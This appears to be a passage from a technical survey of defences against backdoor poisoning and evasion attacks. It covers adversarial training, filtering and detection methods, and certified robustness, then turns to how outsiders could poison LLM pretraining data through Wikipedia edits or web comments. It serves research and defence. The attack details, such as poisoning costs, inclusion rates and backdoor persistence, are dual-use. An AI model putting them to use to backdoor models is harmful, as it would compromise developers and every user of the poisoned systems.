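Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from the finished model and trains the model to ignore it, worked better after adversarial training. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. The trigger it reconstructed from an adversarially trained ImageNet network looked something like the real one, perhaps because such networks rely on visible features. The labels differed between the networks here too. Weng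 and colleagues nevertheless suggested combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick defense against both attacks.

### Why later tests disagreed

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that adversarial training by itself removes some backdoors almost completely. They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Six poisoned 10% of the data, and the clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8 steps. The table gives the attack success rates after adversarial training and after their method, A-ABL, which adds a filter.

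| Trigger | Adversarial training alone | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in *BadNets* | 100% | 1.3% |
| Patch computed from a model | 100% | 1.4% |
| Patch, correct labels | 100% | 0.6% |
| Stripes that vary with the image | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Faint pattern computed for each image | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 3.6% | 3.3% |
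| Average | 59.2% | 3.0% |

The main difference is how far the trigger changes each pixel compared with the perturbations used in training. The blended picture had an opacity of 0.1, so each pixel moved a tenth of the way towards the value of the corresponding pixel in that picture. Where the two values differed by 80 steps, the pixel changed by 8, and a perturbation of 8 steps could undo the change. Removing the trigger from a poisoned image raises the loss, so adversarial training tends to remove it, and the network seldom learns from an intact trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the blending and warping backdoors began to weaken at perturbations of 2 steps and were suppressed at 8, while patches survived 8 steps.

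The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor also depends on whether the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. Weng and colleagues used correct labels, and ordinary networks learned their backdoor poorly, so adversarial training had plenty of room to strengthen it. Six of the seven attacks in the table used wrong labels. Ordinary networks already learn such backdoors almost perfectly, so adversarial training can only weaken them or leave them unchanged.

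Poison rate explains less of the disagreement. Zhao and Wressnegger report that adversarial training suppresses even patches when the rate is low enough, and they tested rates down to 0.1%. But the sticker that Weng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 remained effective at 1%, so a developer can't assume 1% is low enough.

In their 2023 survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues warn that adversarial training may be ineffective against backdoors planted through poisoned data. That is right for visible patches but too pessimistic for faint triggers. According to Zhao and Wressnegger, Yinghua Gao and colleagues had already linked a trigger's visibility to its resistance to adversarial training in 2023. Gao's group trained models against spatial distortions of the image as well as changes to pixel values, which suppressed both patches and whole-image triggers but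 needed much more computation.

### Filtering out the triggers that survive

A-ABL avoids that expense by removing the visible triggers before adversarial training begins. It has three stages:

1. The developer trains an ordinary network on all the data for 20 passes.
2. The developer perturbs every training image by up to 2 steps and checks how well the network still predicts the label in the dataset. A clean image usually changes class, but a patch holds the prediction in place. The method sets a cut-off between the two groups automatically and discards the images that resist.
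3. The developer trains a new network on the remaining images, using ordinary adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8 steps. This suppresses the faint triggers that got through the filter.

The original anti-backdoor learning method detects poisoned images by how unusually fast a model learns them. Zhao and Wressnegger found that this fast learning disappeared when the poison rate fell from 10% to 1%, but the model's predictions on images with a patch were still resistant to perturbation.

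On CIFAR-10, the filter cut the poison rate for the simple patch from 10% to 0.13%. It left the rate for the blended picture at 10%, and for the warping attack it discarded so little of the poison that the rate rose to 11.5%. The last stage dealt with both the blended and warping attacks. When the GTSRB traffic-sign data contained no poison, the filter still discarded about half the images, though clean accuracy after adversarial training was only about two points lower than without the filter.

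Averaged over the seven attacks, A-ABL lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%, from 59.2% with adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.9%, and robust accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.2%. The attack success rate also fell from 55.4% to 1.3% on GTSRB and from 58.2% to 1.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, with little change in clean or robust accuracy.

Adversarial training causes nearly all the loss in clean accuracy. Ordinary networks trained on the same filtered CIFAR-10 data reached 93% to 94%, about 11 points higher than the adversarially trained networks. A developer who isn't worried about evasion might therefore prefer the original anti-backdoor learning method, which averaged 88.5% clean accuracy in these tests, with an attack success rate of 11.2%.

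Zhao and Wressnegger did not test an attacker who knew about A-ABL. They also measured robust accuracy with a fairly short search of ten gradient steps, so a stronger evasion attack might lower it. A-ABL did worst against the warping attack at a poison rate of 20%, with a clean accuracy of 72.2%, a robust accuracy of 37.2% and an attack success rate of 14.3%. This attack also adds distorted decoy images, so it altered 60% of the training set in total.

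Adversarial training can also help other filters. One defence, D-ST, sorts the training data into clean, suspicious and poisoned images. With D-ST alone, the blended trigger still succeeded 55.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained adversarially on the images D-ST had labelled clean or suspicious, the rate fell to 6.0%.

### Erasing a backdoor with adversarial examples

A developer who receives a finished model can't filter its training data, but may be able to use evasion attacks to find a backdoor. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran untargeted evasion attacks, which aim to cause any misclassification, on backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The models assigned between 38% and 52% of the perturbed images to the backdoor's target class, depending on which class that was. They report that clean models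 spread their mistakes roughly evenly over the classes.

The perturbed images also resembled triggered ones inside the network. Just before the last layer, the features of an image perturbed against a model with a *BadNets* backdoor were on average 0.97 away from those of the triggered image and 2.09 away from those of the same image perturbed against a clean model.

The backdoored small classifier shows why this happens. Its boundary is where the first feature equals $0.034+0.25\,t$, with $t$ being the second feature, the trigger. The shortest route from class B to class A therefore raises $t$ by 0.25 for every 1.0 that the first feature falls. An evader attacking the clean version would not change the second feature. Niu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models, under assumptions about how well separated the classes are and how large the perturbation is.

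This suggests a way to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The developer perturbs images against the backdoored model, gives them their correct labels and continues training the model on them. The network responds similarly to perturbed and triggered images, so training on perturbed images with many different labels breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

#### Progressive Unified Defense

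Niu and colleagues built this idea into a method called Progressive Unified Defense. The developer needs a small extra dataset, which may itself contain poison. In the tests it was 10% of the poisoned training data. The developer first screens it with SPECTRE, a filter that looks for outliers among the features, and then repeats five steps:

1. Perturb the images in the extra dataset, keep their labels, and fine-tune the model on them.
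2. Fine-tune the model on the unperturbed images, to recover the clean accuracy lost in the first step.
3. Average the parameters of the models from all rounds so far, which gives a steadier "teacher" model.
4. Look for poison in the extra dataset by comparing the teacher with the original backdoored model, then apply SPECTRE again.
5. Train the model to unlearn the labels of the images identified as poisoned.

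If $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model's parameters after the current round and $\eta_t$ is the previous teacher, the new teacher is

$$\eta_{t+1}=\alpha\,\eta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.99 at first and 0.999 later. The lower value lets the teacher forget the early models sooner, while they still contain much of the backdoor. In the fourth step, the original model gives a poisoned image the attacker's label and the teacher tends to give the true one, so the images on which the two disagree most are the likeliest to be poisoned.

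As the backdoor weakens, the perturbed images no longer resemble triggered ones, and the first step becomes ordinary adversarial training. Continuing the procedure therefore also makes the model more robust to evasion.

Weng and colleagues found instead that adversarial training made a patch trigger stronger, but in their experiments the poisoned images stayed in the training set, so the network kept learning to use the trigger. Niu and colleagues remove nearly all of the poisoned images. How the backdoor was created may also matter, since the backdoor from Pang and colleagues' jointly optimised attack remained after adversarial retraining.

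On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rates of five attacks from 99–100% to 0.3–1.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 94–95% to 92–94%. The results on GTSRB and on ten classes of ImageNet were similar. Much of the benefit seems to come from the first two steps. When the developer had an extra clean dataset half the size, running those two steps once reduced the success rates on CIFAR-10 to 0.5–1.4%.

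The evidence on evasion is harder to interpret because Niu and colleagues do not state the size of the perturbations. In one experiment, their defence raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model with a blended trigger from 0.2% to 59%. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 76% with the defence and 77% with ordinary adversarial training. Weng and colleagues, and Zhao and Wressnegger, measured only 45% to 49% for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of 8 steps, so Niu and colleagues probably used smaller perturbations or a weaker attack. Niu and colleagues also did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

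Wei and colleagues' shared adversarial unlearning, from 2023, uses a narrower set of perturbed images. It finds those that the backdoored model and the model under repair misclassify in the same way, since a mistake that both models make may come from the backdoor. It then trains the model under repair to classify these images correctly, or at least differently from the backdoored model.

### Rejecting both kinds of input

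A developer can also check each input as it arrives instead of repairing the model. In *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) designed UniGuard, a detector for both triggered and adversarially perturbed inputs. Both kinds of input look like one class, but the model classifies them as another, so their internal representations must depart from the path that ordinary inputs follow somewhere between the first layer and the last. The depth at which this happens varies by attack, so a detector that examines only one layer may miss it.

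UniGuard therefore records the output of every convolutional layer, which gives 18 sets of numbers for the network in the main tests. It compresses each set to 400 numbers and treats the results as a signal over time, with each layer as one moment. A small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, reduces the signal to 60 numbers. A Fourier transform then converts these to frequencies, which Fu and colleagues say makes unusual signals stand out more. Finally, an anomaly detector learns a small region that contains nearly all ordinary inputs and rejects anything outside it.

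The developer needs full access to the model and some clean inputs to train the detector, but no examples of attacks. Fu and colleagues report that 100 clean inputs are enough. The developer also chooses what share of legitimate inputs the detector rejects by mistake.

When set to reject 1% of legitimate images, UniGuard caught 98.7% to 99.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images across five backdoor attacks and rejected 0.6% to 1.0% of legitimate ones. One of the attacks used a trigger that varied with the image and worked only on a single class, a type that defeats many other detectors. Fu and colleagues then ran seven evasion attacks on each of the five backdoored models. UniGuard caught 96.0% to 99.3% of the perturbed images that had fooled the model.

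UniGuard leaves the model unchanged, so it reduces clean accuracy only by rejecting legitimate inputs. Fu and colleagues report detection rates for evasion rather than robust accuracy, but their figures allow a rough comparison with adversarial training. The evasion attacks fooled the models in 72% to 96% of attempts, and the detector missed at most 4% of those successes, so fewer than 4% of attempts would have fooled the model and escaped detection. Adversarial training does much worse on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy is under 50%. However, Fu and colleagues tested standard attacks aimed only at the classifier. An evader who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once, and Weng and colleagues note that many defences against evasion have later failed.

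False alarms would also be a problem for a busy service. If one input in 10,000 were malicious, a million inputs would include 100 malicious ones. UniGuard would catch about 97 of them and reject about 10,000 legitimate inputs, so 99% of its alarms would be false.

Fu and colleagues also tested the method on text, on audio and on models that predict numbers instead of classes. They describe it as the first detector to cover both attacks, but *UniGuardian* (2025) had presented a detector for language models four months earlier that covers backdoors, adversarial inputs and prompt injection.

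### When defences conflict

Developers may need several defences at once, including some unrelated to evasion or backdoors. Testing every combination takes a lot of work. A simple rule is to combine defences that act at different stages, such as one before training and another during it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, checked this rule against eight combinations from earlier work and 30 they tested themselves. The rule's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to combinations that work and combinations that don't, was 40% on the first set and 36% on the second, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

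The paper's own method, Def\Con, predicts whether two defences will conflict by checking for two problems. The later defence may overwrite changes that the earlier one made, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. The method's balanced accuracy was 90% on the eight earlier combinations and 86% on the 30 new ones. The first figure is based on very few cases, but the method needs no experiments, so a developer could use it to decide which combinations to test.

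Duddu and colleagues class defences against evasion and poisoning as compatible, arguing that both suppress outliers in the training data. The two papers they cite for this use training methods designed to defend against both attacks. Their rating therefore doesn't mean that ordinary adversarial training on poisoned data protects against backdoors, and the results of Weng and colleagues contradict that idea.

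They found a clearer conflict between adversarial training and watermarks. A developer can watermark a model by planting a backdoor in it, then prove ownership by showing that a suspected copy responds to the same trigger. Adversarial training can suppress the watermark along with any other faint trigger. Duddu and colleagues cite work in which the owner avoided this by using larger perturbations for the watermark than for the adversarial training.

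## 2020 to 2026: proofs against poisoning and evasion

The joint defences by Zhao and Wressnegger, Niu and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues did well in tests, but none of those tests included an attacker who knew about the defence. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) expected attackers to keep breaking new backdoor defences, so in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* they looked for a way to prove robustness instead. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that no attack within stated limits, even one not yet invented, can change a model's prediction. So far, researchers have certified only small models or small amounts of poison.

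### What a certificate covers

Write $f_D(x)$ for the label that a model trained on data $D$ gives to an input $x$. A certificate against both poisoning and evasion states that

$$f_{D'}(x')=f_D(x)$$

for every training set $D'$ and input $x'$ that the attacker could make from $D$ and $x$. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe what the attacker could make with four limits:

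- how many training examples may change
- how far the input in each of those examples may move
- how much its label may change
- how far the test input may move.

The certificate covers only evasion when the attacker cannot change the training data, as with the guaranteed radius from randomised smoothing, and only poisoning when the attacker cannot change the test input. The limits on training and test changes also affect each other, since a prediction that holds against ten poisoned examples may hold against only three when the attacker can also alter the test input. Rose and Oprea note that earlier work usually reported only one of these limits.

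A certificate applies to one prediction, whereas the sanitisation bound by Steinhardt and colleagues applied to the average test loss. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated attack. Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for each test input, so a model's accuracy after training on any single poisoned set may be higher.

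### Voting among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certificate that requires little more than counting votes. The developer splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the most common prediction. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by $k$ and used the remainder. Inserting or deleting one example, however unusual, therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. They also sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds, because otherwise a model could change even though its data had not.

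Suppose that 38 of 50 models vote for the winner and 12 for the runner-up. At worst, each poisoned part moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 13 such changes the vote is tied at 25 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the smaller index number, so the prediction survives 13 changes if that is the winner and 12 if it is the runner-up. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction survives

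$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. Here $t$ is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two different parts. A certificate for 13 changes therefore covers only six altered examples.

The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which certified accuracy was at least 50%.

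| Data | Models | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so using more models raises the maximum but leaves each model with less training data. MNIST digits are easy enough that 3,000 poor models still make a good ensemble, but on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs the extra models reduced both accuracy and the certificates. Training is fast because each network trains on so few images. Based on the reported times, the 3,000 MNIST models would take about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor and the 50 CIFAR-10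 models about 75 minutes.

The CIFAR-10 certificate covers far fewer poisoned images than known attacks use. A certificate for nine changes covers nine added images or four altered ones, whereas in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used about 75 mislabelled images to plant a backdoor in a network trained on that dataset. Voting may withstand more poisoned images in practice, because the proof assumes that each one changes a vote in the attacker's favour.

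The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and learn the classes from the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate and certified accuracy was 50% against 392 flipped labels. But the developer has to trust every image for this to work.

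*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces *finite aggregation*, which enlarges the certificates by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence with $N$ training examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. Voting among models that learn from as little data as possible comes within a constant factor of this limit. If the conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from models that need fewer examples.

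### Counting only the stable votes

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work on models trained without poison. The certificate applies to one fixed input, so if that input carries a trigger that fools clean models, the certified answer is wrong.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, removed this condition for triggers up to a chosen size. The developer trains the separate models as before, then uses an existing evasion certifier to check each model's prediction on the incoming input. A model abstains if the certifier can't prove that its prediction is stable. In the worst case, the attacker can turn every abstaining model into a vote for the runner-up by changing the input. With $N_1$ stable votes for the winner, $N_2$ for the runner-up and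 $N_3$ abstentions, the prediction survives

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. Suppose that eight of the 38 votes for the winner in the earlier example are unproven. The numbers are then 30, 12 and 8, and $(30-12-8)/2=5$. If an attacker poisons five parts, the winner has 25 stable votes left, the runner-up has 17, and the eight unproven models can bring it up to 25. The tie rule is the same as before, so the prediction survives five changes if the winner has the smaller index number and four if it does not. Allowing for changes to the test input has cut the certificate from 13 to 5.

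Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor. The attacker altered 600 of the 600,000 training files (0.1%) and could change up to three features in each file. Partition voting and PECAN both used 3,000 models, each trained on about 200 files, and gave an answer only when a certificate covered this much poison.

| Defence | Triggered malware missed | Triggered malware detected | Triggered malware with no answer | Clean test files classified correctly | Clean test files with no answer |
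|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% | – | 98% | – |
| Best outlier filter | 29% | 71% | – | 94% | – |
| Partition voting | 34% | 42% | 24% | 79% | 5% |
| PECAN | 2% | 29% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25% | 75% | – | 89% | – |

PECAN reduced the share of missed malware from 67% to 2%, mostly by abstaining, and it detected slightly less of the triggered malware than the undefended classifier did. A certificate for 600 altered files must cover 1,200 insertions and deletions, which requires a lead of 2,400 votes. So at least 2,700 of the 3,000 models must make the same stable prediction. A company could send the files on which PECAN abstains to an analyst, but these would include more than half of its ordinary files.

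The result for partition voting shows why the stable votes are needed. Its answers on the missed malware had certificates, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes. The three changed features must have evaded these weak models even without the poison.

On images, Zhang and colleagues tested the patch attack from *BadNets* with 0.2% poison. On two classes of CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images), PECAN reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 0.9% but gave no answer on 77% of triggered images. On MNIST, it reduced the rate from 85% to 0.5%, with no answer on 19%. But their MNIST setting made PECAN identical to partition voting, so that result does not measure the benefit of checking each vote.

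Most evasion certifiers also work only on small networks or are slow on larger ones. PECAN's other image tests used fully connected networks with four layers. When Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger certifier on 100 networks of the standard ResNet design, certifying one TinyImageNet input took 42 minutes.

### Adding noise to the training data

A developer can extend randomised smoothing from evasion to poisoning by treating training and prediction as one calculation whose input is the training set and the test input. The developer adds noise to both, trains a model, records its answer, and repeats this many times. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy datasets are much the same with or without them, so the share of models giving each answer can't change much.

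Wang, Cao and colleagues showed that a guarantee against changes to both training and test images was possible in principle, but found it of limited use. According to *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), the test used 100 black-and-white digits from two classes, and the guarantee covered changes to two pixels in total across all the training images and the test image.

RAB, a method by Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every training input and to the test input. The formula for ordinary smoothing still gives the guaranteed radius $R$, but the attacker's changes to all the inputs now count together:

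$$\sqrt{\|x'-x\|_2^2+\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|_2^2}\ <\ R$$

With $\sigma=1$ and a 90–10 split, $R$ is 1.28. If an attacker alters 99 training images and the test image equally, the guarantee covers changes of less than 0.128 to each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.128 is equivalent to changing one pixel per image by about 13% of its range.

Weber and colleagues tested RAB on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a small subset of ImageNet and spam data. Levine and Feizi report that, for 13,007 MNIST images of two digits, the largest change RAB could certify against was equivalent to changing a total of two pixels across the whole training set. The version they describe did not cover changed labels, and it required training each of its many models on a noisy copy of the entire dataset.

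#### Small random samples

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combined noise with bagging, which trains each model on a small random sample of the data. Bagging alone can certify a prediction against poisoning. Suppose an attacker has altered 60 of 60,000 examples and each model trains on 100 drawn at random. The chance that a model's sample contains no poison is $0.999^{100}$, or 90.5%. The poison therefore can't change the share of models giving any particular answer by more than 9.5 percentage points. If the vote is 60–40, the winner keeps at least 50.5%. BagFlip also protects against changes to the test input by randomly replacing some feature values in both the sampled examples and the test input.

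How much noise a model can tolerate depends on the data. BagFlip could replace 20% of the pixels in MNIST digits, but Zhang and colleagues had to reduce this to 5% on CIFAR-10 and the malware data to keep the models accurate. This left little certified accuracy. They compared BagFlip with PECAN against an attacker who could change only one feature in each example. On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 models had higher certified accuracy at every poison rate tested. With 600 models, it was ahead only up to a rate of 0.23%. BagFlip could not certify anything against patches as large as those in the *BadNets* tests.

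Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. BagFlip uses 1,000 models, and preparing the lookup table for its certificates took eight hours on MNIST, whereas PECAN needs only the short formula above. BagFlip's certificates have a small chance of being wrong because the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models, while PECAN's certificates do not depend on chance.

Each new combination of noise and limits used to need its own proof. Rose and Oprea propose a general method, which covers RAB and BagFlip as special cases. It starts from a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and bounds how far an attack can change the distribution of the noisy, randomly sampled data. If $\beta_j$ is the probability that a sample contains $j$ poisoned examples, and $\delta_j$ limits the difference that those examples can make, the total difference is at most

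$$\tau=\sum_j\beta_j\,\delta_j$$

The developer then checks whether a difference of $\tau$ could change the winner. In the bagging example, $\delta_0$ is 0 and the other $\delta_j$ are at most 1, which gives the 9.5 points. Adding noise lowers the other terms when the attacker can make only small changes to each example. Rose and Oprea used this to certify bagging with several kinds of continuous noise, which earlier methods could not do.

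A related method, differentially private training, uses noise to limit how much any one example can affect the trained model. Its original purpose was to keep the model from revealing personal data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the idea to backdoors.

### Bounding every training step

Voting and smoothing replace the developer's model with an ensemble. Another approach keeps the ordinary model and works out every set of parameters an attacker could have made it learn.

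The small classifier is easy to certify. Suppose an attacker can move each of the 200 training examples by up to 0.1. Each class average then moves by at most 0.1, so the boundary stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If the attacker can also move the test input by up to 0.1, B inputs above 0.2 and A inputs below −0.2 are still classified correctly. This gives a certified accuracy of 94.5%, compared with a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

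Lorenz and colleagues do the same for neural networks in FullCert. They replace each number in the training data with an interval containing every value the attacker could give it, then carry out each training step with intervals to get an interval for every parameter. To certify a prediction, they pass an interval for the test input through the network and check that every possible output has the correct label.

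The intervals soon become too wide. Subtracting the interval from 1 to 2 from itself gives −1 to 1, although any number minus itself is 0, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both numbers are the same. Each training step subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the gradient from the parameters. If the parameter's interval extends $r_t$ on either side of its centre and the gradient's extends $g_t$, the new interval extends

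$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\lambda g_t$$

The uncertainty can therefore never shrink during training, even when further steps would bring the real models closer together.

Lorenz and colleagues tested three-layer networks on two tasks. One was Two-Moons, whose 1,000 training points have two features each and form two interlocking half circles. The other was telling 1s from 7s, with 9,831 MNIST digits for training. When training started from scratch, certified accuracy was 75% on Two-Moons with changes of up to 0.001 to every feature, and 60% on the digits with changes of up to 0.0001 to every pixel. A model that gave every input the same label would have a certified accuracy of about 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

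Starting from a model already trained on 100 trusted examples gave better results. Training time was reasonable. A two-layer network took 7.6 seconds to train on Two-Moons with intervals and 0.5 seconds without. Lorenz and colleagues call FullCert the first deterministic certifier against both poisoning and evasion. PECAN had already provided such certificates for an ensemble, so FullCert is better described as the first for ordinary single models.

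Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training (2024) is a similar approach that bounds the effect of poison on each gradient step. It can cover attackers who alter only a limited number of examples, whereas FullCert covers attackers who alter all of them slightly. It works with many kinds of model trained by gradient descent and can handle larger models than exact methods, but its bounds may be too loose to be useful. When Sosnin and colleagues tested existing bounding methods on small datasets in 2026, the certified accuracy was 0%. They attribute this to each poisoned example making up a larger share of a small dataset.

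Sosnin and colleagues' exact method from 2026 has no such looseness, but they tested it only on single linear layers trained on 80 flowers, 320 diabetes patients or 100 artificial points. With an hour of computing per problem, they could prove which attack on the artificial points was worst only when five or fewer labels were flipped. The number of possible attacks grows quickly, from 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 to 75 million ways to choose five. If time runs out, the solver still gives a valid but inexact limit on the damage. The method can account for a trigger by letting the attacker change the test inputs too, but the experiments covered only poisoning.

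### Attackers outside the limits

An attacker does not have to stay within these limits. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that certificates against small input changes do not cover physical or semantic triggers, such as a pair of glasses. They also do not cover an attack that is small by one measure but large by the measure used in the proof. For example, Lorenz and colleagues found that FullCert could certify robustness to tiny changes in every feature and BagFlip to arbitrary changes in a few, but neither did well at the other task.

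Raising the limits is not always desirable, because some small changes should alter a prediction. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the example of a handwritten 1 that becomes a 7 when a horizontal line is added to the top.

The objection is weaker against partition voting, which limits only the number of examples. An image the attacker adds can change at most one vote, whether it shows glasses, patches or anything else, and an existing image the attacker alters can change at most two. To get past the certificate, the attacker has to supply more poison. That may be easy for someone who can upload thousands of images, and the developer usually doesn't know how many examples came from an attacker. But filters find larger amounts of poison more easily, though they had trouble finding the 0.1% of poisoned malware files. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using certificates and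 filters together.

*CBD* (2023) makes a similar case for combining certified training with its own method, which certifies that a detector will recognise certain backdoored models. Certified training most easily rules out weak attacks, such as those with little poison, while detectors most easily catch strong ones. Together they would cover every attack if any attack too strong for the training certificate were strong enough for the detector. On CIFAR-10, where voting certifies nine insertions, a wide range of attacks could be too strong for the certificate but too weak for the detector.

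An early survey, *Backdoor Learning* (2020), judged certified defences generally weaker in practice than those without proofs. The malware results are consistent with this, since the best outlier filter caught far more triggered files than PECAN and kept much higher accuracy on clean ones. But the filter's 29% miss rate applies to that attack, and an attacker who knew about the filter might raise it, whereas an attacker who kept within PECAN's limits could not change any of its certified answers.

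Such an attacker could still try to make the system give no answer. The 2021 paper *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* describes backdoors whose trigger makes certification fail, so that the system has to fall back on a human or a simpler model. On MNIST, the researchers tried to repair the model by deleting its least active neurons, aiming to restore certified robustness on triggered inputs to the 90.8% measured on clean ones. Even with 75% of the neurons deleted, it reached only 38.0%. Mehra and colleagues' poisoning, which shrinks certified radii, could also cause more refusals. A malware scanner can safely refuse to answer only if the company holds the file until someone has checked it.

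## 2023 to 2026: poisoned text in language models and agents

Certificates against poisoning cover only small models or small amounts of poison, and language models are very large. In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. This text is too long for anyone to read in full and comes largely from the public web, where anyone can write. In post-training, developers use smaller, mostly private sets of examples to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

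### How outsiders reach the training data

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was published, and may get different images from the ones the list's makers saw. Other datasets are periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, and a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that moderators reverse minutes later.

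Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two image datasets for $60. That is about 40,000 pictures in the smaller dataset, LAION-400M. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of ten datasets, and older datasets were easier to poison. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted a check that downloaded pictures match the originals.

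For text, they estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, a collection used to train open language models. Wikipedia is a smaller share of newer collections. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them, although this share of documents is not quite comparable with the earlier share of text.

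Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the rest of the web. They asked how often text that an outsider posts in a page's comment section would reach a finished training set, and split the answer into three steps:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page kept})$$

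The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from. To avoid interfering with real sites, they added their own comments to saved copies of these pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the added comments, and the filters used for Dolma 3 then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share. The filters kept 7.2% of the pages when the original comments were left in place, so they rejected most pages for reasons other than the added comments.

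The estimate depends on one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. It also assumes that the sites' spam defences never block a comment. Advertisements, another way for outsiders to put text on a page, did not work because crawlers leave them out of the text they save. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed nonsense but kept about two thirds of the slanted claims they had planted.

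### The same 250 documents at every size

Early experiments measured poison as a share of a language model's training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a poison rate of 0.001% was enough to plant a backdoor that survived post-training and made models output nonsense. If attackers always need a fixed share, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

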